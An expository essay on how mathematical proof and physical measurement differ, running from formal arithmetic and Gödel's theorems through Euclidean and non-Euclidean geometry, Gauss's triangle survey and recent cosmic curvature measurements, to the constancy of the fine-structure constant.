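# Proof, measurement and the limits of self-certification

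## What a proof shows and what a measurement shows

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions to a conclusion. A measurement is a procedure for estimating a quantity in the world, such as a length or a mass, and stating how far off the estimate may be. The two support different sorts of statement and go wrong in different ways, although either can leave people about as sure of something as they ever get, and in everyday speech people call both "proving" it.

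People who prove and measure things are part of the world they describe. Can they show, without relying on their own concepts and methods, that those concepts and methods leave nothing out?

The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, and a short proof establishes that no fraction equals √2. Measuring the diagonal can't establish this, because a ruler gives a reading of about 1.414 with some doubt about the last digit, and many fractions lie within that range of doubt. Landsman recounts in *Philosophy of Mathematical Physics* that Plato had already noticed that nobody could infer the result from a drawn triangle. Landsman also describes a gradual shift since Plato from treating the premises of a deduction as self-evident truths to treating them as assumptions, which is how the modern notion of proof treats them.

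### Two and two, proved and weighed

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, *axioms* (the sentences it starts from) and rules of inference, which determine when one sentence follows from others. A *derivation* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, is an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A person or a machine can check a derivation line by line, because the check doesn't depend on what the sentences are about.

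Arithmetic gives a small example. Start with 0 and an operation that takes each number to the one after it; write next(n) for the number after n. Then 1 is short for next(0), 2 for next(1), 3 for next(2) and 4 for next(3). Two axioms define addition:

- the zero rule: a + 0 = a
- the successor rule: a + next(b) = next(a + b)

The definition is *recursive*, which means that the second rule reduces each sum to one with a smaller number, until the first rule gives the value of the last sum. Here is the derivation of 2 + 2 = 4.

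| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 2 + next(1) | definition of 2 |
| = next(2 + 1) | successor rule, with a = 2 and b = 1 |
| = next(2 + next(0)) | definition of 1 |
| = next(next(2 + 0)) | successor rule, with a = 2 and b = 0 |
| = next(next(2)) | zero rule, with a = 2 |
| = next(3) | definition of 3 |
| = 4 | definition of 4 |

The proof relies on two rules of inference. One allows a step from a statement about every a to the same statement about a particular a, and the other allows a term to be replaced with an equal one. The table contains no reference to apples, fingers or anything else that people count.

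Suppose a laboratory weighs two small weights and finds that each has a mass of 2.00 grams, with a *standard uncertainty* of 0.01 grams. The standard reference for such statements is JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which several international scientific and standards organisations run jointly. The guide treats a measurement result as a measured value together with an uncertainty, meaning the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. The standard uncertainty expresses that doubt as a standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread. Its symbol is the Greek letter σ, so physicists call it "sigma". If the doubt follows a bell curve, the probability that the true value lies within one sigma of the measured value is about 68 per cent, and within two sigma about 95 per cent.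 A result "five sigma" away from a prediction differs from it by five standard uncertainties.

The best estimate of the two weights' combined mass is 4.00 grams. If the errors in the two weighings are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 0.01² + 0.01², or about 0.014 grams. If both errors come from the same badly adjusted scale, they go in the same direction and the combined uncertainty is 0.02 grams. Choosing between these figures requires knowledge of the scale, which is why JCGM insists that evaluating uncertainty is never a purely mathematical task. Part of the uncertainty estimate comes from the statistics of repeated readings, and part from other information, such as a calibration certificate. The calculation also depends on a *measurement model*, a formula that connects the instrument readings to the quantity of interest, in this case by adding the two masses.

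Suppose the scale showed 3.90 grams with both weights on it. People would suspect the scale, a chipped weight or, as a last resort, the model, but nobody would revise arithmetic. Models are sometimes wrong. For example, two litres of alcohol poured into two litres of water make noticeably less than four litres, because the mixed molecules pack more closely. Two and two are still four, but it was a mistake to assume that volumes of different liquids add up as numbers do.

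Repeated measurement can also support the claim that a quantity stays the same. A quantity has *empirical constancy* if nobody has detected a change in it, within a stated uncertainty and over a stated range of conditions. Better instruments narrow the uncertainty and longer series of measurements widen the range, but the claim is still limited by both.

### What is left without the axioms

A proof also carries a qualification, which the *deduction theorem* makes exact. Let A stand for some axioms and S for a statement derived from them. The theorem says that logic alone then proves the conditional "if A, then S". Some textbooks prove this as a theorem about their system. Others, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), build it in as a rule that allows us to conclude "if A, then S" once we have derived S from A. It works even for systems with infinitely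 many axioms, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of them. In the example, logic alone proves that if the zero rule and the successor rule hold, then 2 + 2 = 4.

Logic alone cannot prove the second half, "2 + 2 = 4", without the "if". An *interpretation* of a formal language fixes which objects the language is about and what each non-logical symbol stands for. A *model* of some sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. Suppose we keep the ordinary numbers but let "+" stand for an operation that always gives 0. Then "2 + 2 = 4" is false, and so is the zero rule, although "if", "every" and "equals" keep their usual meanings. The rules of classical logic are sound, meaning that they never lead from premises true in an interpretation to a conclusion false in it. Anything they prove from no premises must therefore be true in every interpretation. Since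 "2 + 2 = 4" is false in the interpretation above, logic alone can establish it only conditionally.

One version of the sum needs no arithmetical axioms. If exactly two things are red, exactly two are blue, and nothing is both, then exactly four things are red or blue. Logic with a sign for identity is enough to prove this. But it is another "if" sentence, so it doesn't establish whether any particular box holds two red things.

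A proof shows that a statement must hold if certain axioms hold, a status called *relative necessity*. Even this depends on rules of logic, some of which are disputed. Classical logic allows a step from "it is not the case that not-P" to P. Intuitionists, who do not accept that every meaningful sentence is either true or not true, reject this step, and with it the usual proof of "P or not-P". Classical logic also lets anything follow from a contradiction, which logicians who work on paraconsistent systems reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists philosophers who think one logic is uniquely correct, pluralists who accept several, and a few who accept none. These disputes hardly affect 2 + 2 = 4, since intuitionists accept both of the rules behind the table, but they matter a good deal for more advanced theorems. Adding a disputed rule as a premise does not help, since a reasoner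 still needs some rule to draw a conclusion from that premise.

A system is *consistent* if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. Under classical rules an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, so a system is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. A consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, a system whose only axiom is "2 + 2 = 5", with no rules for addition, is consistent because some unusual interpretation of the symbols makes the axiom true. A system with axioms of its own is *sound* if it proves only statements that are true in the intended interpretation. The intended interpretation here is the ordinary numbers, so this system is not sound.

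### Necessity and certainty

Necessity is about whether something could have been otherwise, while certainty is about how sure someone may be of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) illustrates the difference with a person who arrives at a necessary truth by guessing or wishful thinking. Their belief could not have been false, but they are not entitled to be certain of it. Conversely, someone who thinks "I exist" can hardly be mistaken, even though they would not have existed if their parents had never met.

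A third case combines features of both. People needed experiments to discover that gold has atomic number 79. Yet on a view that the philosopher Saul Kripke made influential, gold could not have had any other atomic number, because a substance with a different one would not be gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) sets out this view.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* distinguishes *psychological* certainty, or feeling sure, which a person can have about the weather in Paris for no reason at all, from *epistemic* certainty, which depends on the person's grounds. Epistemic certainty bears on proof and measurement, and a measurement can provide more of it than a proof, contrary to what many people expect. Someone who has read a three-hundred-page proof once may reasonably be less sure of the theorem than of the mass of a well-tested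 weight, even though the theorem, if true, could not have been false, while the weight could easily have been heavier.

There are different kinds of necessity. It is *logically* necessary that it is not both raining and not raining in the same place at the same time, because this follows from the laws of logic. It is *mathematically* necessary that 7 + 5 = 12. In *Modal matters*, Bueno and Shalkowski (2020) say that the sum does not just happen to be 12. Most philosophers would call such truths unconditionally necessary, but that is a thesis about mathematics that no derivation establishes. It is *physically* necessary that nothing travels faster than light, because the laws of nature rule it out. As Bueno and Shalkowski point out, the speed of light does not follow from logic or mathematics, so someone had to measure it. The same fact can therefore be necessary given the laws of nature and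 contingent in a wider sense. Some philosophers deny this wider contingency and hold that the laws could not have been different. Even if they are right, we could not discover the laws by reflection alone. Measurement finds no violations within its limits, but to conclude that violations are impossible is a further inference.

### Three meanings of "complete"

"Complete" has caused more trouble in this area than any other word because it has three meanings, and people keep using proofs about one meaning to argue about another.

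A *logic* is complete if it proves every valid formula, that is, every formula true in all interpretations. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "if", "every" and "some", is complete in this sense. He did this by showing that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model.

A theory is *complete*, or *negation-complete*, if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Many useful theories are incomplete. The axioms for groups, a basic structure in algebra, leave open whether a·b always equals b·a, because this is true only in some groups. Mathematicians had hoped for a complete theory of arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 ended that hope. These theorems do not conflict with his completeness theorem of 1930. First-order logic proves every sentence that holds in all models of the arithmetical axioms, but an undecided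 sentence holds in only some of them.

In everyday speech, a *framework*, meaning the concepts, assumptions and methods with which a reasoner describes the world, is complete if it leaves out nothing real. *Coverage* is a better word for this because it distinguishes the property from the other two senses of completeness. A theory can be negation-complete with almost no coverage. For example, in a language whose only non-grammatical word is "equals", the single axiom "there is exactly one thing" proves or refutes every sentence but describes almost nothing. Conversely, a physical theory might name every kind of thing that exists and every law they obey, yet leave some question about whole numbers undecided.

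So results about one sense do not transfer to another without an extra premise, and published arguments often leave the premise out. Scientific American's *Beware of 'Theories of Everything'*, an opinion piece, goes directly from Gödel's theorem about consistency proofs to the conclusion that any scientific theory is incomplete. In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, Wolchover (2026) quotes the physicist Claus Kiefer, who does supply a premise. He holds that a final theory of physics should contain no undecidable statements, and concludes that space and time must consist of separate, countable points. But Gödel's theorems are about the whole numbers, which are already countable, so countable points would not by themselves rule out undecidable statements. The logician Rachael Alvir points out in the same article that a larger system can settle a sentence that a smaller one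 leaves open, which makes "undecidable" a relation between a sentence and a system.

Tulenheimo (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, distinguishes two goals physicists might have. If they want a mechanical procedure that lists every truth about the universe, they have reason for alarm. If they want a description that fits the universe and no differently structured alternative, Gödel's theorem does not forbid it in the same way.

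### The claim about self-certification

An *embedded reasoner* is a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, as every scientist is. A *non-circular certificate* is an argument for a framework's reliability or coverage that does not rely on that framework. The claim to test is that no embedded reasoner can give a non-circular certificate of its own framework's coverage. This could be true even if the framework leaves nothing out, because the claim is about what the reasoner can show.

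Read as mathematics, the claim is one of impossibility. Someone defines a class of systems, such as formal theories or computer programs, defines what it would mean for them to certify coverage, and proves that no system in the class can do it. The usual tool is a *diagonal argument*, which constructs an item that differs from every item on a given list, or a sentence that refers to itself. Like any proof, this kind has relative necessity, meaning that its conclusion must hold for whatever fits the definitions. Whether a human being or a scientific community fits them is a separate question, and partly an empirical one.

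*Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) argues for something close to this reading. It reasons that observers belong to the universe, so a theory of the universe must refer to itself. Self-reference brings logical conflicts, it continues, so any theory that claims to be universal is incomplete. But self-reference doesn't always bring conflict. "This sentence contains five words" refers to itself and is true. The paper's conclusion is also stronger than the claim about certificates, because it denies coverage itself.

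The epistemological reading concerns justification and needs no theorem. Any argument for coverage uses premises and methods. If these belong to the reasoner's framework, the argument is circular, and if they come from elsewhere, the same question arises about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress for certainty: grounds can make a belief certain only if the grounds are certain too, and it is hard to see what could be certain without grounds. To end the regress, a reasoner would need an *unconditional truth*, one that somebody could show without relying on any axiom, method or assumption open to question. The regress should worry someone who wants a guarantee more than someone who is content with good reasons that fall short of one.

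The two readings can lead to different answers. An inconsistent system with classical rules proves every sentence of its language, including any that expresses its own reliability, so a formal self-certificate may provide no justification. And a proof that systems of some type cannot prove their own coverage does not rule out weaker evidence, such as a long record in which the framework could describe everything that turned up. Whether a good past record is a reason to expect a good future one is the problem of induction.

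## The angles of a triangle, proved and measured

The angles of a triangle sum to 180 degrees. Euclid proved this in the *Elements* around 300 BC, and anyone can check it with a protractor. It is therefore both a theorem and a claim about the world that a careful enough measurement might contradict. When two weights put on a scale together give an unexpected reading, nobody revises arithmetic. But physicists eventually concluded that Euclid's geometry is only approximately true of physical space, and philosophers still disagree about whether that counts against the theorem.

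### Euclid's proof

The proof starts with a triangle ABC whose side BC is extended beyond C to a point D. A line CE runs from C, on the far side of AC from B, so that the angle ACE equals the triangle's angle at A. The lines AB and CE are then *parallel*, meaning they never meet, however far they are extended. Three angles at C together make up the straight line BD, so they sum to 180 degrees: the triangle's own angle at C, the angle ACE (which equals the angle at A) and the angle ECD. The proof is complete if ECD equals the triangle's angle at B.

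This last equality needs the *parallel postulate*, the fifth postulate of the *Elements*. According to the postulate, if a straight line crosses two others and the two inner angles on one side of it sum to less than 180 degrees, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. In the proof, BD crosses the lines AB and CE. If ECD were larger than the angle at B, the inner angles above BD would sum to less than 180 degrees and the lines would meet above it. If ECD were smaller, they would meet below it. But AB and CE are parallel and never meet, so the two angles are equal.

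The rest of the proof works without the postulate. The line CE still exists and never meets AB, but nothing guarantees that it makes the angle with BD that the proof needs. Mathematicians spent some two thousand years trying to derive the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions, because it seemed less obvious than they did, since it concerns what happens at a distance that may be enormous.

### Triangles on a sphere

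The shortest route between two points on a sphere runs along a *great circle*, such as the equator or a line of longitude, so great circles serve as the straight lines of a sphere. A route that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, follows it a quarter of the way round the Earth and goes straight back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles, which sum to 270 degrees.

On any surface of constant curvature, the angles α, β and γ of a triangle obey the formula

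α + β + γ − π = K × F

Here the angles are in radians, so π is 180 degrees. F is the triangle's area and K is the curvature, which is 1/R² for a sphere of radius R. The polar triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, so its area is 4πR²/8, or πR²/2. Multiplying this by 1/R² gives π/2, or 90 degrees, which is the difference between the triangle's angle sum of 270 degrees and 180 degrees.

For a sphere, the formula follows from adding areas. Two great circles cut the sphere into wedges like pieces of orange peel, and a wedge with angle α has area 2αR². When the three sides of a triangle are extended into full circles, each of its angles gives a pair of opposite wedges. These six wedges cover the triangle three times, its mirror image on the far side of the sphere three times, and everything else once. Their total area, 4(α + β + γ)R², is therefore the area of the sphere, 4πR², plus 4F. Dividing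 by 4R² and rearranging gives the formula.

On a flat surface, the curvature K is zero and the angles of a triangle sum to 180 degrees. If K is negative, the sum is smaller. Whether K is positive or negative, the difference from 180 degrees shrinks with the triangle's area, so small triangles look Euclidean. The angles of a triangle of one square kilometre on the Earth sum to about 0.005 arcseconds more than 180 degrees (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

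The sphere didn't settle the question about the parallel postulate, because it also violates other assumptions of Euclid's. Any two great circles meet, so there are no parallels and nobody could draw the line CE.

### A geometry without the parallel postulate

Around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently published a geometry that keeps Euclid's other assumptions but allows more than one parallel to a line through the same point. In this *hyperbolic* geometry, the angles of every triangle sum to less than 180 degrees. Neither man found a contradiction in it, but this didn't prove that it was consistent.

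In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami found hyperbolic geometry inside Euclid's. The *pseudosphere*, a surface in ordinary space shaped like the flared end of a trumpet, has constant negative curvature, and the shortest routes on it behave like hyperbolic lines. It has an edge, so it represents only a piece of the hyperbolic plane. A second model, which Beltrami described and Felix Klein developed in 1871, represents the whole plane.

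Klein's model is the inside of a circle drawn on ordinary flat paper. A "point" is a point inside the circle, and a "line" is a chord without its endpoints. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first one inside the circle, so the parallel postulate fails. Klein also had to redefine distance, because the lines would otherwise be too short to satisfy Euclid's other assumptions. Under his definition, a point a fraction r of the way from the centre to the edge is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) from the centre. This distance is about 1.47 for r = 0.9, 2.65 for r = 0.99 and 3.80 for r = 0.999. It grows without limit as r approaches 1, so nobody inside could reach the edge. Angles need a new definition too. The angles of a triangle of chords add up to 180 degrees when measured with an ordinary protractor, but to less than that under the model's definition.

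With these definitions, every axiom of hyperbolic geometry becomes a theorem of Euclidean geometry about chords of a circle. If someone derived a contradiction from the hyperbolic axioms, translating the derivation line by line into statements about chords would give a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. So hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is, which logicians call *relative consistency*. This also explains why two thousand years of attempts to prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms failed. If the postulate followed from them, hyperbolic geometry would be inconsistent, and so Euclidean geometry would be too.

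The models don't show that Euclidean geometry is consistent. Coordinates only reduce that question to one about numbers. The models also don't show which geometry describes the space between mountains or galaxies, which someone has to find out by measuring.

### Gauss's triangle

Carl Friedrich Gauss had concluded by about 1816 that a consistent non-Euclidean geometry was possible, though he published nothing about it. In the early 1820s he surveyed the kingdom of Hanover, and in 1823 he measured the angles of the triangle formed by three peaks in central Germany, the Hohenhagen, the Brocken and the Inselsberg. Scholz's *C.F. Gauß' Präzisionsmessungen terrestrischer Dreiecke und seine Überlegungen zur empirischen Fundierung* (2004) gives the sides as 69, 85 and 107 km and the area as about 2,920 square kilometres, which agrees with the area of about 2,930 for a flat triangle with these sides.

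Gauss expected the angles of his triangle to add up to 14.853 arcseconds more than 180 degrees because the Earth is round. He measured an excess of 14.211 arcseconds, 0.642 less than expected. Breitenberger, in *Gauss's geodesy and the axiom of parallels* (1984), puts this difference at less than two thirds of a second.

Historians disagree about whether Gauss meant this as a test of space. The story goes back to his friend Wolfgang Sartorius von Waltershausen, who wrote in 1856 that Gauss had cited this triangle as evidence that the parallel axiom is approximately right. In 1972 the historian Arthur Miller called the story a myth and traced it to a misreading of Gauss's 1827 paper on curved surfaces. Gauss used the same triangle there to check whether the Earth's slight departure from a perfect sphere matters to a surveyor. Scholz replies that informed historians had never based the story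 on that paper, and that Miller's article does not mention Sartorius.

Breitenberger is more careful, accepting that Gauss described the triangle in conversation as an approximate check of the axiom but arguing that Gauss measured it to link his survey with neighbouring ones and never planned to investigate space. Marder, Deegan and Sharon (2008) side with Breitenberger in *Gauss on the mountaintops*, published in *Physics Today*, and add that the great triangle checked the results from 26 smaller ones. They were answering a letter under the same title from Robertson (2008), who argues that light rays between peaks travel through space and don't follow the Earth's surface, so the measurement could only have tested three-dimensional space.

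Robertson is right about the light but doesn't account for the instrument. A surveyor levels a theodolite before using it, so it measures horizontal angles, not those of the tilted triangle that the light rays form. Scholz calculates that a slight curvature of space would still show up almost unchanged in the sum of the horizontal angles, so the data could test space whether or not Gauss meant them to. Scholz claims only good circumstantial evidence that he did. Gauss wrote to Franz Taurinus in 1824 that measurements on the Earth or in the sky might reveal the constant of a non-Euclidean geometry, if it was of a suitable size. By 1831 he was telling another correspondent that experience showed the constant to be enormous compared with anything measurable. The letters fit with Gauss having checked his own results with the question in mind, but they don't show that he chose the triangle for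 that purpose.

Gauss's test could be circular, because he needed the size and shape of the Earth to know how much excess to expect, and surveyors had worked these out by assuming Euclidean geometry. Scholz answers that the surveyors had used triangles with about a tenth of the area, in which any curvature of space would have had a correspondingly smaller effect. Scholz also says that Gauss left the great triangle out when he adjusted the rest of his network.

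If the whole shortfall of 0.642 arcseconds (3.1 millionths of a radian) came from curved space, the square of the radius of curvature would be the triangle's area divided by this angle, giving a radius of about 30,600 km. The measurement therefore excludes only radii below roughly 30,000 km, which is less than five times the radius of the Earth.

Even this is generous, because it ignores the uncertainty in the shortfall. Gauss put the typical error of a direction in his network at 0.48 arcseconds. Each angle is the difference of two directions, so the sum depends on six. If the same figure applied to the great triangle and the errors were independent, the standard uncertainty of the sum was about 1.2 arcseconds, and at two sigma the triangle excludes only radii below about 14,000 km. General relativity predicts a deviation, because the Earth's mass curves the space around it, but Scholz cites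 a calculation that puts the effect on this triangle at about one ten-millionth of the shortfall.

### The curvature of the universe

Cosmologists now use much larger triangles. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred separation between galaxies. Physicists can calculate this length, so it serves as a ruler at many distances from the Earth. The ruler and the lines of sight to its two ends form a long, thin triangle. The angle the ruler spans in the sky depends on its distance and on the curvature of space. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, shows the same ruler at a far greater distance.

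The usual measure of curvature is Ω_K (also written Ω_k), which equals −K multiplied by the square of the *Hubble length*, the speed of light divided by the present expansion rate, or about 14 billion light-years. Because of the minus sign, a positive Ω_K means negative curvature and an "open" universe, in which the angles of a large triangle sum to less than 180 degrees. A negative Ω_K means a "closed" universe, and zero means that space is flat.

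The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combines its second data release with measurements of the microwave background and finds Ω_K = 0.0023 ± 0.0011, about two sigma from zero. If space were exactly flat and the uncertainty correct, a deviation at least this large would occur by chance about one time in thirty. The DESI team reports no significant preference for a curved universe. Its July 2026 update, *DESI DR2 Results IV*, adds measurements of distant hydrogen gas and finds 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which the team also considers consistent with flatness.

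In *It's All Ok* (2025), Chen and Zaldarriaga convert the value 0.0023 into a radius of curvature of 21 Hubble lengths, or about 300 billion light-years. They explain that over the distances to most of the galaxies in the survey, this much curvature changes the apparent size of the ruler by only a few hundredths of a per cent, too little to notice. The galaxies therefore fix the expansion rate almost independently of curvature. Over the distance to the microwave background, the change is about 0.35 per cent, which a comparison can reveal. Gauss's survey had the same structure, with small triangles to establish the scale and a large one in which curvature would show. At the same two-sigma limit, the cosmological measurement excludes open universes with a radius of curvature below about 15 Hubble lengths, some 10²⁰ times Gauss's 30,000 km.

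The result depends on a model of how the universe has expanded. The standard model assumes that *dark energy*, whatever is making the expansion speed up, has a constant density. When the DESI team allowed that density to vary and added supernovae (exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance), its estimate of Ω_K fell to 0.0011 ± 0.0013 with one collection of supernovae and 0.0006 ± 0.0013 with another. This happens because curvature and dark energy affect distances in similar ways. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) explains that a fit can therefore attribute the effects of one to the other.

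The combined value also hides a disagreement between the datasets. In *Do low-redshift observations open the doors to an open universe?* (2025), Wang, Mena and colleagues find Ω_K = −0.0078 ± 0.0055 from the microwave background alone, which leans towards a closed universe, whereas DESI's galaxies with supernovae favour an open one by about two sigma. In *The open-Universe signal* (2026), Wu argues that the preference for an open universe is an artefact. He left out the microwave background, combined DESI's galaxies with supernovae and two other kinds of late-universe data, and fitted curvature first in the standard model and then in four extensions of it.

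| What the model allows besides curvature | Ω_K |
|---|---|
| nothing (standard model) | 0.049 ± 0.037 |
| dark matter with some pressure | 0.006 ± 0.047 |
| dark energy with a different pressure | −0.001 ± 0.046 |
| an exchange of energy between dark matter and dark energy | 0.002 ± 0.046 |
| "holographic" dark energy, which depends on the size of a cosmic horizon | −0.004 ± 0.045 |

In each extension the value drops almost to zero. The extended models without curvature also fit the data somewhat better than the standard model, though the evidence for them is weak to moderate on Wu's scale. However, the initial value of 0.049 ± 0.037 was only 1.3 sigma from zero, so there was little sign of curvature to explain. Wu did not reanalyze DESI's value of 0.0023, which depends on the microwave background.

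If the signal came from too rigid a model of dark energy, it should disappear in an analysis that assumes no particular model. In September 2026 Turner, Dhawan and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, assuming only that the expansion history is smooth. With three collections of supernovae they found Ω_K = 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, each with an uncertainty of 0.10 to 0.15. They conclude that too rigid an expansion history is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the three results share the same DESI data, so they aren't independent confirmations, and one of the values became negative when the team left out the nearer supernovae. Values this large would also mean a radius of curvature of only about two Hubble lengths, against the 21 that follow from DESI's combined figure. At least one of these numbers must be far wrong, and the newer study's is more likely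 to be, because its uncertainties are wide.

Other recent results don't settle the matter. Using South Pole Telescope data, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds the universe 1.0 sigma from flat without DESI's galaxy data and 1.9 sigma from flat with it. In October 2026, *TDCOSMO 2026* combined arrival times of light that takes different routes around massive galaxies with data from the Planck satellite, and obtained −0.003 ± 0.004. But the two data sets, taken separately, give conflicting expansion rates when the model allows curvature. The Euclid space telescope's measurements of galaxy clustering and the bending of light, due in June 2027 according to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (2026), should add evidence. So far, nobody has detected a departure from flatness that would persist under a reasonable change of assumptions.

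### What such a measurement tests

Immanuel Kant would have said that no such measurement could test geometry. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he used this theorem as an example. He wrote that a philosopher who only analyses the concept of a triangle will never find the sum of its angles, but a geometer extends a side, draws a parallel line and sees it. Kant concluded that geometry tells us something new without relying on observation. He explained this by claiming that space is the form in which humans perceive things outside themselves, so everything we perceive in space must obey geometry.

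The difficulty for Kant is that physicists came to use a non-Euclidean geometry to describe what they observe, and it worked better than Euclid's. The consistency of hyperbolic geometry does not refute him, although people often suppose it does, because he never claimed that denying Euclid leads to a contradiction. If it did, analysing concepts would have been enough to prove Euclid's geometry.

Henri Poincaré concluded instead, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), that the choice of geometry is a *convention*, like the choice between metric and older units. If astronomers found a large triangle of light rays whose angles did not sum to 180 degrees, they could give up Euclidean geometry, or keep it and say that light does not travel in straight lines. Poincaré imagined a world inside a sphere that is hot at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the edge. Everything in it, including measuring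 rods, shrinks as it moves outwards, and light bends in a matching way. The inhabitants would measure their space as hyperbolic, while an outsider could describe the same facts as Euclidean space with uneven temperatures. Poincaré held that neither description is truer, but he expected physicists always to choose Euclidean geometry because it is the simplest.

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, uses a geometry in which curvature varies from place to place, because this makes the theory as a whole simpler. This refutes Poincaré's forecast that physicists would keep Euclidean geometry, but not his argument that experience tests only geometry and physical laws together. In his 1921 lecture "Geometry and Experience", Einstein separated pure geometry, which deduces theorems from axioms and is certain but makes no claim about the world, from practical geometry, which adds that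 real measuring rods and light rays behave like the lines in the axioms. Practical geometry is a branch of physics, and measurements can refute it. Einstein granted that Poincaré's argument was right, strictly speaking, but he thought that physics in its present state had to treat rods and clocks as given. He credited this attitude with leading him to general relativity.

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine extended the point about testing things together to all knowledge, arguing that statements are tested against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, something in the group has to change, but logic and observation do not determine what. People can keep any statement if they change enough of the others, and they can revise any statement, including the laws of logic. On this view, no sharp line separates truths that depend on meaning alone from truths that depend on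 the world. A theorem and a measured value differ only in degree, according to how much else people would have to change if they gave one of them up.

As a surveyor, Gauss assumed that the angles should fit Euclid, so he treated the misfit of 0.642 arcseconds as an error of observation. Someone who trusted the observations more could treat the same misfit as a limit on the curvature of space. The number alone doesn't determine which interpretation is right. Cosmologists face the same problem when they disagree about whether a two-sigma deviation is due to curvature, dark energy or faulty supernova data.

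The usual reply to Quine builds on Einstein's division. A measurement can refute the application of a theorem but not the theorem, because Euclid proved that the angles sum to 180 degrees *if* his axioms hold. A triangle of light rays with a different sum would show that light rays in our space do not satisfy the axioms. It would not refute the conditional, just as the missing volume in a mixture of alcohol and water does not refute 2 + 2 = 4. Physicists adopted general relativity without anyone withdrawing Euclid's theorem, which supports the reply. People also correct a proof by finding a faulty step, whereas they correct a measurement by taking better data.

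Quine could answer that the conditional still rests on logic, which he also thought open to revision. He mentioned a proposal to drop a law of classical logic to simplify quantum mechanics. But few physicists have accepted such proposals, and the intuitionists who reject classical rules do so for philosophical rather than experimental reasons. Quine's case for revisability is therefore strong for the claim that the angles of a physical triangle add up to 180 degrees, but much weaker for the conditional that Euclid proved.

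Some later philosophers accept that geometry is revisable but deny that it is just one more hypothesis. In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), Michael Friedman defends a *relativised a priori*, meaning principles that must be in place before anyone can test a theory but that scientists may replace in a revolution. Einstein's equations for gravity, for example, make no sense without the mathematics of curved spaces, so no observation could have supported them before that mathematics existed. In *Conceptual Change and the Philosophy of Science* (2015), Stump uses this idea against Quine. He grants that such principles are ultimately empirical but argues that Quine misses an asymmetry, because scientists could not state or test ordinary claims without them. In one of his examples, a researcher who finds something growing in a new Petri dish throws it away as contaminated, without considering that life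 might have arisen in it spontaneously. That question was once open, but biologists now rely on the answer to tell whether a dish is sterile.

Cosmic curvature has preconditions of this kind. Turner and colleagues point out that their method still assumes that the universe is much the same everywhere and in every direction on large scales, and that a single number describes its curvature. Without these assumptions, Ω_K would not stand for anything they could measure. Cosmologists can test for evenness by counting galaxies in different regions, but they need the galaxies' distances, which they usually calculate with a model that assumes the universe is even.

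## The fine-structure constant and the speed of light

Measurements of cosmic curvature rely on the distances of galaxies, which astronomers infer partly by comparing light from a galaxy's atoms with light from the same kinds of atom on Earth. They take for granted that the laws of physics contained the same numbers when the light set out. These numbers are the *fundamental constants*, and physicists have looked especially hard for changes in one of them, the *fine-structure constant*, or alpha:

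α = e² / (4πε₀ħc)

Here e is the electric charge of a proton, ε₀ relates charges to the electric fields they produce in empty space, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The units cancel, so alpha is *dimensionless*, a pure number of about 1/137.036 whether people measure in metres or feet. It sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, as Murphy explains in *A limit on variations in the fine-structure constant* (2022). In a hydrogen atom, the electron typically moves at about alpha times the speed of light. If alpha were different, chemical bonds would work differently and atoms would absorb different frequencies of light.

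### Why physicists look for changes in pure numbers

Suppose physicists tested whether light was slowing down by timing a pulse along a metal rod, and found a century later that it took more ticks of a clock to reach the end. Light might have slowed, but the rod might also have grown, or the clock might be ticking faster. The rod's length depends on the size of its atoms, which depends on the electron's charge and mass and on Planck's constant. The clock depends on the same quantities. The experiment yields only a number of ticks, so physicists couldn't tell whether the light, the rod or the clock had changed.

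Uzan (2024) concludes in the review *Fundamental constants* that experiments can reveal changes only in dimensionless constants, because every measurement compares two physical systems. If alpha changed, nobody could tell whether the charge e, the reduced Planck constant ħ or the speed of light c was responsible. Physicists could attribute the change to e by choosing units that keep c and ħ fixed, or to c by choosing units that keep e and ħ fixed.

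Uzan defines the fundamental constants of a theory as the smallest set of parameters that the theory cannot explain. The theory has to treat them as constant because it has no equation for how they might change. If it had one for a parameter, that parameter would be a *field*, a quantity that can vary across space and time. The lack of an equation is not evidence that the parameters are constant in nature. That evidence comes from experiments, which have found them constant within the precision of the measurements.

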